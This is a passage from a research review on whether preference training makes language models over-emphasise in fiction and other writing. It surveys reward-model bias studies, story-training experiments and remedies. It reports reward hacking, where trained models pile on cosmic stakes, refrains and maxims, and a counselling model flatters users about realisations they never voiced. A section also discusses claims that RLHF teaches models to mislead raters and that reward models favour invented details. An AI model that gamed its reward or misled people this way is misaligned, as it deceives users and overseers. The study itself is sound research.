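Some models seem to rate writing highly for striking words even when the words make little sense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports on tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. He rewrote three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street in increasingly far-fetched ways, then asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the literary quality out of 10. They gave high marks to nearly meaningless strings of bodily, film-noir and technical words. If a model that rates text this way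 were used as a judge in fine-tuning, it would directly reward constant emphasis. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people judge writing very differently.

The wording of the question can greatly affect which story a model prefers. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), small models chose between an intact story and a scrambled copy of it. When asked which was more creative, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Zephyr picked the intact story 95% and 88% of the time. After SFT, OLMo 2 picked it less than half the time and Zephyr at most 13%. When asked which was better, the same SFT models picked it at least 88% of the time. A developer who asks a small judge which story is more creative may be rewarding oddity instead, though scrambling a story is different from over-emphasising one element of it.

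Jung and colleagues found that models chose style instructions more often when asked what would make a better story than when asked what they could carry out well. This suggests that the models' preference for style doesn't come only from what they can do well. A judge with the same preference might reward atmosphere over plot.

### Who holds this view, and how firmly?

Most people who hold this view present it as a guess. nostalgebraist, writing about fiction by R1 and an experimental OpenAI model, guessed that separately trained models had arrived at the same tricks under similar pressures, a form of convergent evolution. Such convergence is hard to tell apart from copying, since models also learn from each other's text.

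Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described the pressure more specifically in May 2026. He thinks both models were "likely trained through RLHF" on ratings from people with minimal training, and that a small model trained to impress such raters learns superficial tricks. His examples are the noun pairings nostalgebraist picked out, which sound literary for half a second before the reader realises that they mean nothing. This account needs correcting for R1, at least, because the ratings behind its helpfulness reward came from DeepSeek-V3. The tricks had to score well with a model, whose preferences may or may not have come from human raters earlier.

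Alexander's theory also implies that larger models should need the tricks less. Russell and colleagues found that leading models from 2026 over-explained themes, which doesn't fit that prediction very well, although over-explaining a theme is different from piling up metaphors.

Nathan Lambert, who helps train the Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that the accepted style of chat models is "almost entirely applied during post-training". But post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as well as preference-based fine-tuning. Lambert is also complaining about a generally "cringe" style, and over-emphasis might be only part of it.

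*Artificial Epanorthosis*, the July 2026 paper on emphatic self-correction, makes the most explicit argument linking preference training to over-emphasis. It cites evidence that this training may have made words such as "delve" more frequent, and argues that it can do the same for a whole construction, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey." The odds formula supports that possibility, since it applies to any feature that raters prefer. But the paper assumes that raters prefer this construction. The cause remains open even for single words, and the paper calls its own conclusion "inferential".

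The paper's counts allow a rough test. If raters reward confident self-correction in general, models should overuse it in most kinds of writing. Three Claude models used it 2.2 times as often as human authors in speeches, but only about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions and half as often in fiction. The result for fiction was not statistically significant, and the other two would not be significant after correcting for testing seven genres. Raters could like the construction in speeches and dislike it in advice about software, but unless someone measures their preferences, that explanation would fit any pattern of results.

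The counts may also be misleading. The author hand-checked an Italian version of the detector and found that 82% of its hits in model text were real examples, compared with 17% in human text. If the English version makes errors at the same rates, the gap in informal answers nearly disappears, with about 1.1 real examples per 10,000 words for the models and 1.4 for people. In fiction, the models would then have the higher rate, at 3.4 compared with 1.3. That pattern would fit the theory better, but the study still doesn't compare one model before and after preference training.

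### Would raters reward restraint instead?

Lambert's essay also contains a good case against preference training as the cause. The people who create training data are often paid per item, so they may pass over rich, complex answers that take longer to read. Averaging many people's preferences removes quirks. Style competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and is harder to measure. Lambert adds that most users just want to take in the information quickly. On this view, preference training flattens prose. In the table's last row, where raters are assumed to prefer the plain version 62% of the time, training at a β of 0.2 would cut emphatic texts from 10% to under 1%.

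This objection is stronger against some forms of over-emphasis than others. A page of fresh metaphors takes effort to read, so a hurried rater who wants the gist might well prefer a plainer page. But a sentence that states the theme, or calls the council vote a turning point, saves effort because the rater doesn't have to work out the main point. Preference training could therefore remove much of a model's distinctive prose and still reward declared importance and over-explained themes. Constant highlighting would survive only if raters skim the metaphors and take them as a sign of quality, as Alexander supposes. Researchers could show raters the sisters' story with and without its last line, once under time pressure and once at leisure, and record which version they prefer.

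## What do experiments on preference-based fine-tuning show?

Researchers can run the same comparison on a reward model at far lower cost, by scoring the sisters' story with and without its last line. Two recent searches for biases in reward models found many, but none that clearly concerns over-emphasis. A training run in which a reward model scored a language model's stories provides more relevant evidence, because several faults in those stories are recognisably over-emphasis. Researchers have also counted overused words, traced repeated plots through training data and measured emotion in summaries, but these experiments provide only indirect evidence about over-emphasis.

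### Biases in reward models

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led a standard test of reward models at the time. Their method relies on counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in one feature only. A language model makes each pair by editing an existing answer as little as it can. The strength of the reward model's bias towards a feature A is then

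R(A) = average of [r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A)]

taken over many prompts x and many pairs. A second number, J(A), is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer with the feature, with ties counting as half. Wang and colleagues call the feature a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours something the judge dislikes.

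To find features worth testing, the researchers had a language model read scored answers on 20 topics and propose features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. Over several rounds, they tested the proposals, kept the most promising and generated variations on them. This left 17 candidates from seven of the topics. In the final test, three models made the edits, and 10 of the 17 features had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge.

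On questions about politics, the reward model often gave an answer a higher score when it had three spaces between words instead of one. In one round of the search, the extra spaces added 0.41 points on average, although the judge preferred the spaced-out version only 3% of the time. When users asked about events that never happened, adding specific false details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred those answers in only about 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points means a predicted probability of about 93% that people would choose the answer with the invented details.

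None of the 17 candidates concerns emphasis, and none came from the one topic on creative writing. The closest is probably a preference for explaining terms in brackets, as in "a sense of self (a persistent personal identity)", which gives a plain phrase more explanation than it needs. Wang and colleagues also checked seven kinds of formatting on 512 varied prompts and found that the reward model favoured only bold type. Bold type is a form of emphasis, so this reward model does reward some added emphasis, but the check doesn't show whether the bolded words deserved it.

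The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that reward models don't favour over-emphasis, because the search could easily have missed one. The search excludes, by definition, any bias that the judge shares. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tends to pick stories that close with a line about the scarf, J(A) is above 0.5 and the closing line doesn't count as a bias. The instructions also discouraged features that would take large edits to add or remove, which would exclude a scarf in every scene but not a maxim at the end. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases to test the search, it worked best if some answers had the feature and others lacked it, so a habit found in nearly every story would be harder to detect.

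The method would also work well for testing over-emphasis. A researcher could add the closing line about the scarf to stories in which the sisters had quarrelled over it and to stories in which they hadn't. If the line raised the score by 0.5 in both sets, the reward model would be rewarding emphasis whether or not the story justified it. If the line raised the score in the first set and lowered it in the second, preference training would probably make the language model better at matching emphasis to the story.

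A bias in the reward model doesn't necessarily reach the language model. Wang and colleagues note that the favoured text may be so unlike what the language model writes that it never appears during training. For example, none of the sampled answers they checked had triple spaces. But models already write closing maxims, so a bias towards those could reach the language model.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five leading reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases related to the order of answers and towards the styles of particular models. The style bias makes it more plausible that a reward model could learn to reward closing maxims that no rater liked, but the bias could equally come from a model's vocabulary or formatting.

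### Training on a reward model for stories

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a reward model's scores for fiction. Testing a finished reward model can't show the effects of such training. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released model that had already gone through post-training, for another 200 steps on 12,414 story prompts. The reward model was a small Llama model fitted to people's choices between stories. At each step, the language model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. Training then made stories that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the rest less likely.

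One run used the reward model alone. The other added penalties for faults that seemed to be earning high scores. Every five steps, a second language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent stories with their scores and could add one fault to a list. A smaller model then checked every new story against the list, and the reward became

reward = r − 0.5 × (number of listed faults in the story)

Suppose a story that keeps repeating a line from the prompt scores 12.3 and a plainer one scores 12.0. With the reward model alone, the repetitive story ranks higher. If the repetition is on the list, the repetitive story's reward falls to 11.8, below the plainer story's.

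By step 200, GLM 5.2 had listed 15 faults in the fiction run. Some are unrelated to emphasis, such as garbled text or a character whose name changes halfway through. Five resemble forms of over-emphasis already described.

| Step when listed | Fault | Closest form of over-emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The stakes grow to a cosmic scale that the prompt doesn't suggest, as with a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent | Declared importance |
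| 50 | After the story has ended, several more paragraphs repeat its themes and a poetic last line restates them | Over-explained themes |
| 55 | Characters deliver long philosophical lectures in place of conversation | Over-explained themes |
| 85 | A whole society, built around something like toothpaste or bridge engineering, serves as a metaphor for one emotional lesson | Over-explained themes, with some fixation |
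| 90 | A phrase from the prompt returns word for word as a refrain | Fixation |

The refrain most resembles the scarf story, since in both a detail the user supplied takes over the text. The refrain also fits the idea that graders reward stories for displaying what the user asked for. The toothpaste society is more extreme than the scarf story, because its entire setting exists to make one point.

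In the run without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while scores on a separate test, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, fell from a peak of 58.9 out of 100 to 54.8 by the end. In this test, a language model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria. With penalties, the test score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Late in training, the reward model gave stories from the run without penalties a higher average score (12.19, against 10.93 with penalties), even though those stories did worse on the test. By the end, almost all the stories from the run without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A shared word is a sign of mode collapse, but "galactic" also fits the cosmic stakes in the table.

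This is fairly good evidence that a reward model fitted to human choices can favour stories with these faults. GLM 5.2 could list a fault only if it found examples in stories for at least two prompts. But it was instructed to look for faults that the higher-scoring stories had, and the sample was 32 stories, so the patterns it found may be partly due to chance.

The steps in the table come from the run with penalties and record when GLM 5.2 added each fault to the list, not when the fault began. The list could grow by only one entry at a time, so stories may have used lines from the prompt as refrains from the start, even though GLM 5.2 didn't add this fault until step 90. Qwen3.5 may also have had some of these faults before the experiment, since it had already finished its own post-training.

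Length may also explain part of the result. Two of the 15 faults are forms of excessive length, and GLM 5.2's instructions mentioned length as a typical problem. If the reward model favours long stories, an epilogue that restates the theme is an easy way to add length. The over-emphasis would then be a side effect of the preference for length. Counterfactual pairs of equal length could show whether the reward model also favours over-emphasis itself.

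#### The same experiment on counselling

Baldo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model acting as a counsellor. The first fault GLM 5.2 listed, at step 5, was a conversational form of declared importance, in which the counsellor model told people that they had reached an important realisation before they had said anything of the kind. On new conversations, the average number of listed faults per reply almost tripled during training without penalties. It ended at more than four, compared with fewer than two in the run with penalties, and more than 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties had at least one fault by then.

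The same model had more of these faults after training on a preference reward than before it. This is close to the comparison needed to test whether such training causes over-emphasis, but the count combines 20 faults, most of which concern long explanations, hedging or too many questions rather than emphasis.

The preference data for this reward model came from clinical psychologists, so the faults can't be blamed on untrained raters, which is how Scott Alexander explained the superficial tricks in AI fiction. A harmless habit also spread. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, much as the odds formula predicts for a feature with a small advantage in reward.

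GLM 5.2 both listed the faults and graded the results, so its grades could favour the run with penalties. Two other judges agreed with it about the counselling conversations, but Baldo and colleagues describe no such check for the stories. They also did only one run of each kind, so some of the difference between runs could be due to chance.

### Overused words

Researchers began asking whether preference training makes models overuse certain words before they asked the same about emphasis, and some of the overused words mark something as important. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) lists 21 words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024, including "underscores", which rose from 4.5 to 45.2 uses per million words, and "emphasizing", which rose from 8.3 to 41.3. Both are closer than "delve" to calling something important, though a writer may use "underscores"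 for a result that deserves the emphasis.

Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the cause of this overuse in a later paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of a small Llama model, the base model and Llama Instruct, and had each version continue them. Llama Instruct had gone through fine-tuning that included DPO. "Underscore" as a verb appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in Llama Instruct's, about 29 times as often. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. Llama Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more than the human authors did.

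The two versions differ in more than DPO, because Llama Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overused words, which makes preference training the most likely explanation. But Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT accounted for more of Olmo 3's loss of variety than DPO did, so it seems risky to assume that SFT doesn't affect a model's style. Testing a version of Llama saved between SFT and DPO would show how much each contributed.

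#### Do raters prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward also tested whether raters prefer text with more of the suspect words. They had Llama Instruct write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many suspect words it contained. They removed versions with notorious words such as "delve", then chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many suspect words and one that had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit raters there. After exclusions, participants chose the version with more suspect words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

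That preference is tiny, but by the odds formula it would multiply the odds of an abstract full of these words by about 2.6 when β is 0.1. Juzek and Ward chose the pairs with the largest differences in vocabulary, so the preference would presumably be smaller in ordinary pairs.

The experiment's evidence for any preference is also doubtful. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward's other analysis accounts for these repeated ratings, but it tests whether the share of wins differs from zero rather than from 50%, the share expected if there were no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the observed 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is compatible with either a small preference or none.

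The study excluded nearly half its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and discarded ratings made too quickly for the person to have read the text. This is normal practice, but it matters here because the usual argument about preference training is specifically about hurried readers. Including them might have made the preference stronger, or just added noise.

The word "nuanced" seems to have been an exception. The version with more suspect words won only 46.6% of comparisons when it included "nuanced", against 54.5% when it did not. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have noticed the word and been put off by it. If so, raters may reward a habit until they learn to recognise it, which could also be true of closing maxims. Juzek and Ward did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

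Juzek and Ward's experiment does not explain why raters might prefer the words. The raters' age or dialect could play a role, or hurried readers might take scholarly vocabulary as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward also did not train a model on the choices they collected, so they have a difference between two models and a possible preference among raters, but no direct evidence linking the two.

### Lighthouses in the training data

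Researchers can also look for a cause by searching each stage's training data for the habit. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using five bare prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half included a lighthouse, about a quarter had a character called Elias, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

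These words are rare in published novels and in the web text used to train Olmo 3. "Elias", for example, was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels. Hamilton and Mimno searched the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the stories used in reinforcement learning.

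The rise from stage to stage does not clearly show that preference training is responsible. SFT contained far more stories, so it still supplied most of those with one of the words (2,092, compared with 548 for DPO and 370 for reinforcement learning). The highest share also comes from the reinforcement-learning stage, which in Olmo 3 relies heavily on checkable rewards. One dataset with an especially high share, 20.4%, is IF_multi_constraints, and its name suggests practice in following instructions rather than judgements of taste.

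Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, although DPO also learns from the rejected one. They found a lighthouse or an Elias in 8.0% of the preferred stories. If these were equally common in the rejected stories, DPO would do little to make the model write more of them, but if they appeared in only 2%, the model would learn to favour them. Counting them in the rejected stories would show which is the case.

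The low share in SFT may also be misleading. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, and a request for a story about a cartoon hero is unlikely to produce a lighthouse keeper. Among SFT stories that answer a request with no details, the share containing lighthouses might be much higher than 3.0%. Olmo 3's developers released a version from every training stage, so a researcher could give each one the prompt "Write a story" and see at which stage lighthouses become common. Hamilton and Mimno did not make this comparison or retrain any model. They speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which makes lighthouse stories a safe choice, but they leave that question to later work.

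The study measures sameness across stories, which is mode collapse, rather than over-emphasis within each one. A lighthouse may well belong in a story about a lighthouse keeper. The study's closest measure of over-emphasis is its count of the word "light", which appeared in about 84% of the stories, at an average of 3.2 times per story. That is hardly excessive in stories that are set in a lighthouse and average 640 words.

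### What DeepSeek-R1's recipe adds

According to its published recipe, R1 received some preference training in the last 400 steps of its final stage of reinforcement learning, so that training could still explain the habits in its fiction.

Baldo and colleagues' run suggests that 400 steps could be enough to change how a model writes, since its reward model damaged the stories within 200. The comparison is loose, because steps can differ in how much text they use and how much they change the model, and DeepSeek limited its preference rewards to avoid such damage. Preference training could therefore have shaped R1's fiction, but the recipe can't show that it did. Testing this would require comparing stories from R1 just before and just after those 400 steps.

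### Less emotional summaries

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report that preference training made summaries less emotional, which suggests that it doesn't always push models towards striking prose. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then compared SFT with DPO and with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. They used a classifier to score the sentiment of each summary and measured how widely the scores varied. In one example, preference training replaced a phrase like "deeply concerning" with a neutral statement of fact.

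| Training | β | Variance of sentiment | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

Variance was lower after preference training in all six settings. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions more neutral. With PPO at a β of 0.1, the sentiment of the summaries matched the source texts less well than it had after SFT. Removing "deeply concerning" could therefore improve a summary of a mildly worried post, but the changes don't seem to have made the summaries more faithful overall. The trained models apparently gave emotion less weight than the sources supported, which is the opposite fault from over-emphasis.

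Some of the paper's numbers are hard to make sense of. A larger β should keep the model closer to the SFT model, so the variance should move back towards 0.210 as β rises, but it falls further. The main claim of a 30–40% reduction for RLHF also doesn't match the range of 12–65% in the table.

The direction of Krasitskii and colleagues' result is more believable than their explanation, which blames the KL penalty. They say the penalty accounts for 82% of the "negative attribution" on emotional words, but their corresponding figures for the reward model and another part of PPO are 58% and 75%, so the three can't be shares of one total. The figures seem to show how much of each component's own influence was negative, which doesn't establish that the KL penalty was the main cause.

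Even taken at face value, the result counts against only the broad claim that preference training makes all writing more emphatic. It is consistent with the faults in Baldo and colleagues' stories. Raters may prefer calm facts in a summary but high stakes and a moving last line in a story, and the odds formula enlarges either preference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models added emotional words when they revised students' essays, which again suggests that the effect depends on the task.

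Variance in sentiment across summaries also doesn't measure emphasis within a single summary. If every summary contained one equally exaggerated sentence, the sentiment scores might hardly vary. A summary can also overstate an event's importance in a neutral tone, for example by calling a routine council vote a turning point.

### Do models learn to mislead raters?

A stronger version of the argument is that preference training teaches models to make their work look better than it is. A closing maxim, for example, could convince a hurried rater that a story had a point. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) made the general claim, reporting that RLHF can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias they found towards invented details may help explain this result.

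A re-analysis published in 2026 disputes the claim, so it would be unwise to base an explanation of over-emphasis on it. The claim is also unnecessary, because if raters simply liked closing maxims, training would make the maxims more common even if nobody was misled. Similarly, a bias towards invented details in one reward model's scores doesn't show that a language model trained on those scores learned to deceive anyone.

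The table sets out how directly each of these sources bears on whether preference-based fine-tuning causes over-emphasis.

| Study | What it measured | Was training varied? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues, stories | Faults in high-scoring stories, and story quality | Yes, with and without penalties added to a preference reward | A preference reward can favour several kinds of over-emphasis, though it is unclear when they began |
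| Baldo and colleagues, counselling | Number of faults per reply | Yes, in the same way, with counts from the start and end of training | Preference training increased a group of faults that includes declared importance |
| Krasitskii and colleagues | Variation in sentiment across summaries | Yes, SFT against PPO and DPO | Preference training can make some kinds of text less emotional |
| Wang and colleagues | Effect of single features on one reward model's scores | No | Reward models can favour features that a judge dislikes, but no clear case of over-emphasis |
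| Fein and colleagues | Biases in five reward models | No, it tested finished reward models | A reward model may favour one model's whole style |
| Juzek and Ward | Overused words in two Llama versions, and raters' choices | No, it compared released models | Fine-tuning increased some words that declare importance; the raters' preference is uncertain |
| Hamilton and Mimno | Repeated words across stories and in training data | No | Later stages had a higher share of lighthouse stories, which concerns mode collapse |
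| DeepSeek-R1's recipe | The order and type of training | No | R1 had some preference training, with unknown effects on its fiction |

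## Can over-emphasis be reduced, and what do the remedies reveal about its cause?

If asking for restraint stops the model from over-emphasising the scarf, the model can already write a well-proportioned story, and over-emphasis is only its default. If the over-emphasis stops only when developers change the training, something in that training becomes a more likely cause. Remedies are therefore rough tests of the cause. Most of them aim at more varied or better prose in general, so their results bear on over-emphasis only indirectly.

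### Instructions

Telling a model to mention the scarf only once is easy to try. If it works, we learn little about where the habit came from, because an instruction could override a habit learned from either training text or preference-based fine-tuning. A failure could tell us more. If the model treats everything in a prompt as important, "don't dwell on the scarf" might backfire because it mentions the scarf again, while a general request for restraint would not.

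In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to counter mode collapse by showing GPT-4o the stories it had already written for a prompt and asking for another with a very different plot and style. The resulting stories scored well for quality but still varied less than those from small models the researchers had trained on human stories. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such an instruction better.

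Narrower instructions can change the wording without removing the habit. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés and redundant exposition in its own stories, the stories remained almost as easy to identify. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, models changed the content of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. The essay *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* describes chatbot prose that avoids "not X but Y" but still exhausts the reader with one punchy line after another. That is one reader's opinion, but it fits Zamaraeva and colleagues' revision test, in which GPT-6-sol cut "rather than" but added more endings of the form "X, not Y".

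Substitution of this kind would be a clue to the cause. Banning "not X but Y" should lead the model to use other emphatic lines instead if training gave it a general preference for them, but not if the phrase was just the easiest way to continue a sentence. Anyone who bans a phrase should therefore also count its likely substitutes.

### Sampling

Raising the temperature gives less likely words a better chance, so it should help if over-emphasis comes from choosing the most likely continuation too often. It may not help much once training has made emphasis a very strong habit. In the earlier example, 94% of the model's stories were emphatic after preference training at a β of 0.1. If the choice came down to a single word near the end, with one emphatic option and one plain one, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower the emphatic share only to about 80%. It would also make the rest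 of the story more random.

Chung and colleagues cite several studies in which adjusting the temperature improved either quality or variety but worsened the other. Newer sampling methods limit the loss of quality by excluding the least probable words, but this could also preserve over-emphasis. One of them, min-p, excludes any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable word's. If that fraction is a tenth and the emphatic option has a probability of 94%, the cut-off is 9.4%, so the plain option, at 6%, is never chosen.

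A repetition penalty, which makes words already in the text less likely to appear again, would be a better test of whether each mention of an element makes further mentions more likely. If it does, discouraging the second mention of the scarf should prevent many of the later ones. The model might still refer to the scarf in other words, such as "the blue wool", so the test would have to count all references to the scarf, not just uses of the word.

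### Using base models for fiction

Another option is to use a base model, which hasn't gone through the later stages of training. If a base model's stories are well proportioned and the finished model's aren't, one of those stages must be at least partly responsible. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* argues that fiction samples from GPT-3 in June 2020 still read well, and blames RLHF for making later chatbots dull and uncreative. It also points out that one good sample is enough to prove a model can write well, even if others are bad. But a few good samples don't show how often a base model over-emphasises something.

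Comparisons of base and finished models seem to conflict. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by West and Potts in which base models did better than their finished versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. Yet the LLM judge in Karouzos and colleagues' study nearly always preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's. Both findings can be true, since a story can be unpredictable but poorly put together.

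Karouzos and colleagues also tested a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. On story prompts, it kept about 100% of the base model's variety, and the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. Reinforcement learning without a reward for creative writing seems to have left its fiction roughly unchanged, which makes such training a less likely cause of mode collapse in stories. The result can't separate the effects of SFT and DPO, because the model skipped both.

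Some developers try to preserve a base model's freer style in the finished model. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a finished model to insert a marker and then write more like a base model for a stretch. Annotators rated its stories more creative than the ordinary finished model's in 70.3% of cases. Further fine-tuning can therefore restore some of that style, but a more creative story might still over-emphasise the scarf.

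*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the base model further on a varied collection of creative writing before any reinforcement learning. If this reduced over-emphasis while the later training stayed the same, the problem would seem to depend on the text used in the earlier training.

### Learning from professional writers' edits

An ordinary preference pair contains two separate answers, which may differ in plot, length and style at once. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used pairs that differ much less. Professional writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, making about eight changes to each and scoring it from 1 to 10 before and after. The researchers treated the edited version as preferred and trained a reward model on 1,000 of the pairs. The faults they associate with AI prose include purple prose and unnecessary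 exposition, which overlap with constant highlighting and over-explained themes.

They then tested whether the reward model could pick the better of two texts, using 4,729 existing human judgements. It was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a general-purpose reward model from the Skywork family and 40.9% for GPT-4o, which did worse than guessing. In one example, a language model compared a restaurant scene by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with its own version, in which the narrator looks back on a pot of yogurt as the exact moment when class differences first became clear. The model rated its own version higher, citing its emotional depth. It rewarded what looks very much like declared importance, though the researchers chose the example to make a point.

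The reward model did no better than chance (51.0%) on the one set of judgements from the general public. The public and the professionals may like different things, which would support Scott Alexander's suspicion of untrained raters. But the public's judgements may instead have been inconsistent, since no model tested exceeded 60% on them.

To see whether the reward model could improve prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. A model trained on the professionals' edits revised each draft 20 times, and the reward model selected the best revision. Nine experienced writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the selected revision from 1 (best) to 3. The selected revision averaged 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26, so most of the improvement came from the reward model's selection. The random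 revision's rank may also overstate how well the editing model does without selection, because the researchers had already discarded revisions that scored below the draft.

The experts agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual expert agreed only about 55% of the time, so small score differences were a poor predictor of an expert's preference.

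Selection works by finding something the model already writes occasionally. If one revision in ten drops the closing line about the scarf, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will, and a good reward model can pick that revision. Selection is a promising remedy, but the results are weak evidence about the cause of over-emphasis, because Chakrabarty and colleagues did not use the reward model to retrain the models that wrote the drafts. They also scored overall quality without recording which faults disappeared.

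Their reward model also provides a rough test of two other ideas. One is that models dwell on a detail when they have too little else to write about. With prompts of about 30 words, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, compared with 8.9 for award-winning authors. With prompts of 150 to 200 words, the newest models reached about 7.0. Creative-writing students given the same detail reached 8.6, so a shortage of material explains only part of the gap. The longer prompts were also half to three-quarters as long as the passage itself, so the models had much less to invent.

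The other idea is that lighter fine-tuning does less harm. Lambert writes in Interconnects that GPT-4.5 was by all accounts a fairly light fine-tune and produced slightly better prose. But Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model rated its writing no better than that of other models. Lambert may be describing a quality that the reward model doesn't detect, but one model isn't enough to show that lighter fine-tuning does less harm.

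### Changing which preferences count most

Chung and colleagues changed DPO itself. Ordinary DPO gives every pair of answers the same weight. Their version multiplies each pair's loss by δ, a measure of how unusual the preferred story is:

loss = −δ · log σ(β · log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β · log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

Here y₁ is the preferred story, y₂ is the rejected one, and π and π₀ are again the trained and starting models. δ is a weight based on the average distance, in meaning or style, between the preferred story and the other stories for the same prompt. The researchers rescaled these distances so that the most typical story has a weight of 0 and the weights average 1. For example, if four stories have distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their weights are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The model then learns twice as much from pairs in which the most unusual story is preferred as from pairs in which one of the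 middle two is preferred, and nothing from pairs in which the most typical story is preferred.

Chung and colleagues trained small Llama and Mistral models on stories that people had written in reply to prompts on a Reddit forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", all four of GPT-4o's stories were about a new leader's self-doubt. The modified Llama model's stories were about a president who cannot take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage.

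Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won; in the rest, the judges reached no decision.

| Modified DPO compared with | Higher-quality story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% (not significant) | 62% to 26% |

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the method increased variety by 23% and lowered the automatic quality score by 5%. When the training data included at most four stories per prompt, quality fell more noticeably, probably because more pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but reduced variety somewhat.

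The comparison with ordinary DPO is a fairly clean test of cause. Both models started from the same SFT model and learned from the same kind of data at the same β, so the difference in variety must come from the weight given to each preference. Even ordinary DPO gave more varied stories than GPT-4o, so DPO doesn't automatically produce the sameness of commercial models. Chung and colleagues think the extra variety may come from their data, which had several different human stories for each prompt.

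None of this shows whether over-emphasis changed. The authors read summaries, and a summariser would probably have left out a recurring detail such as a scarf. The weights also depend on the whole story, so a tale about a bear prince could get a high weight even if it ends on a grand maxim, and a restrained story about a nervous king could get almost none. The method might therefore produce a hundred different plots that each over-emphasise a different object.

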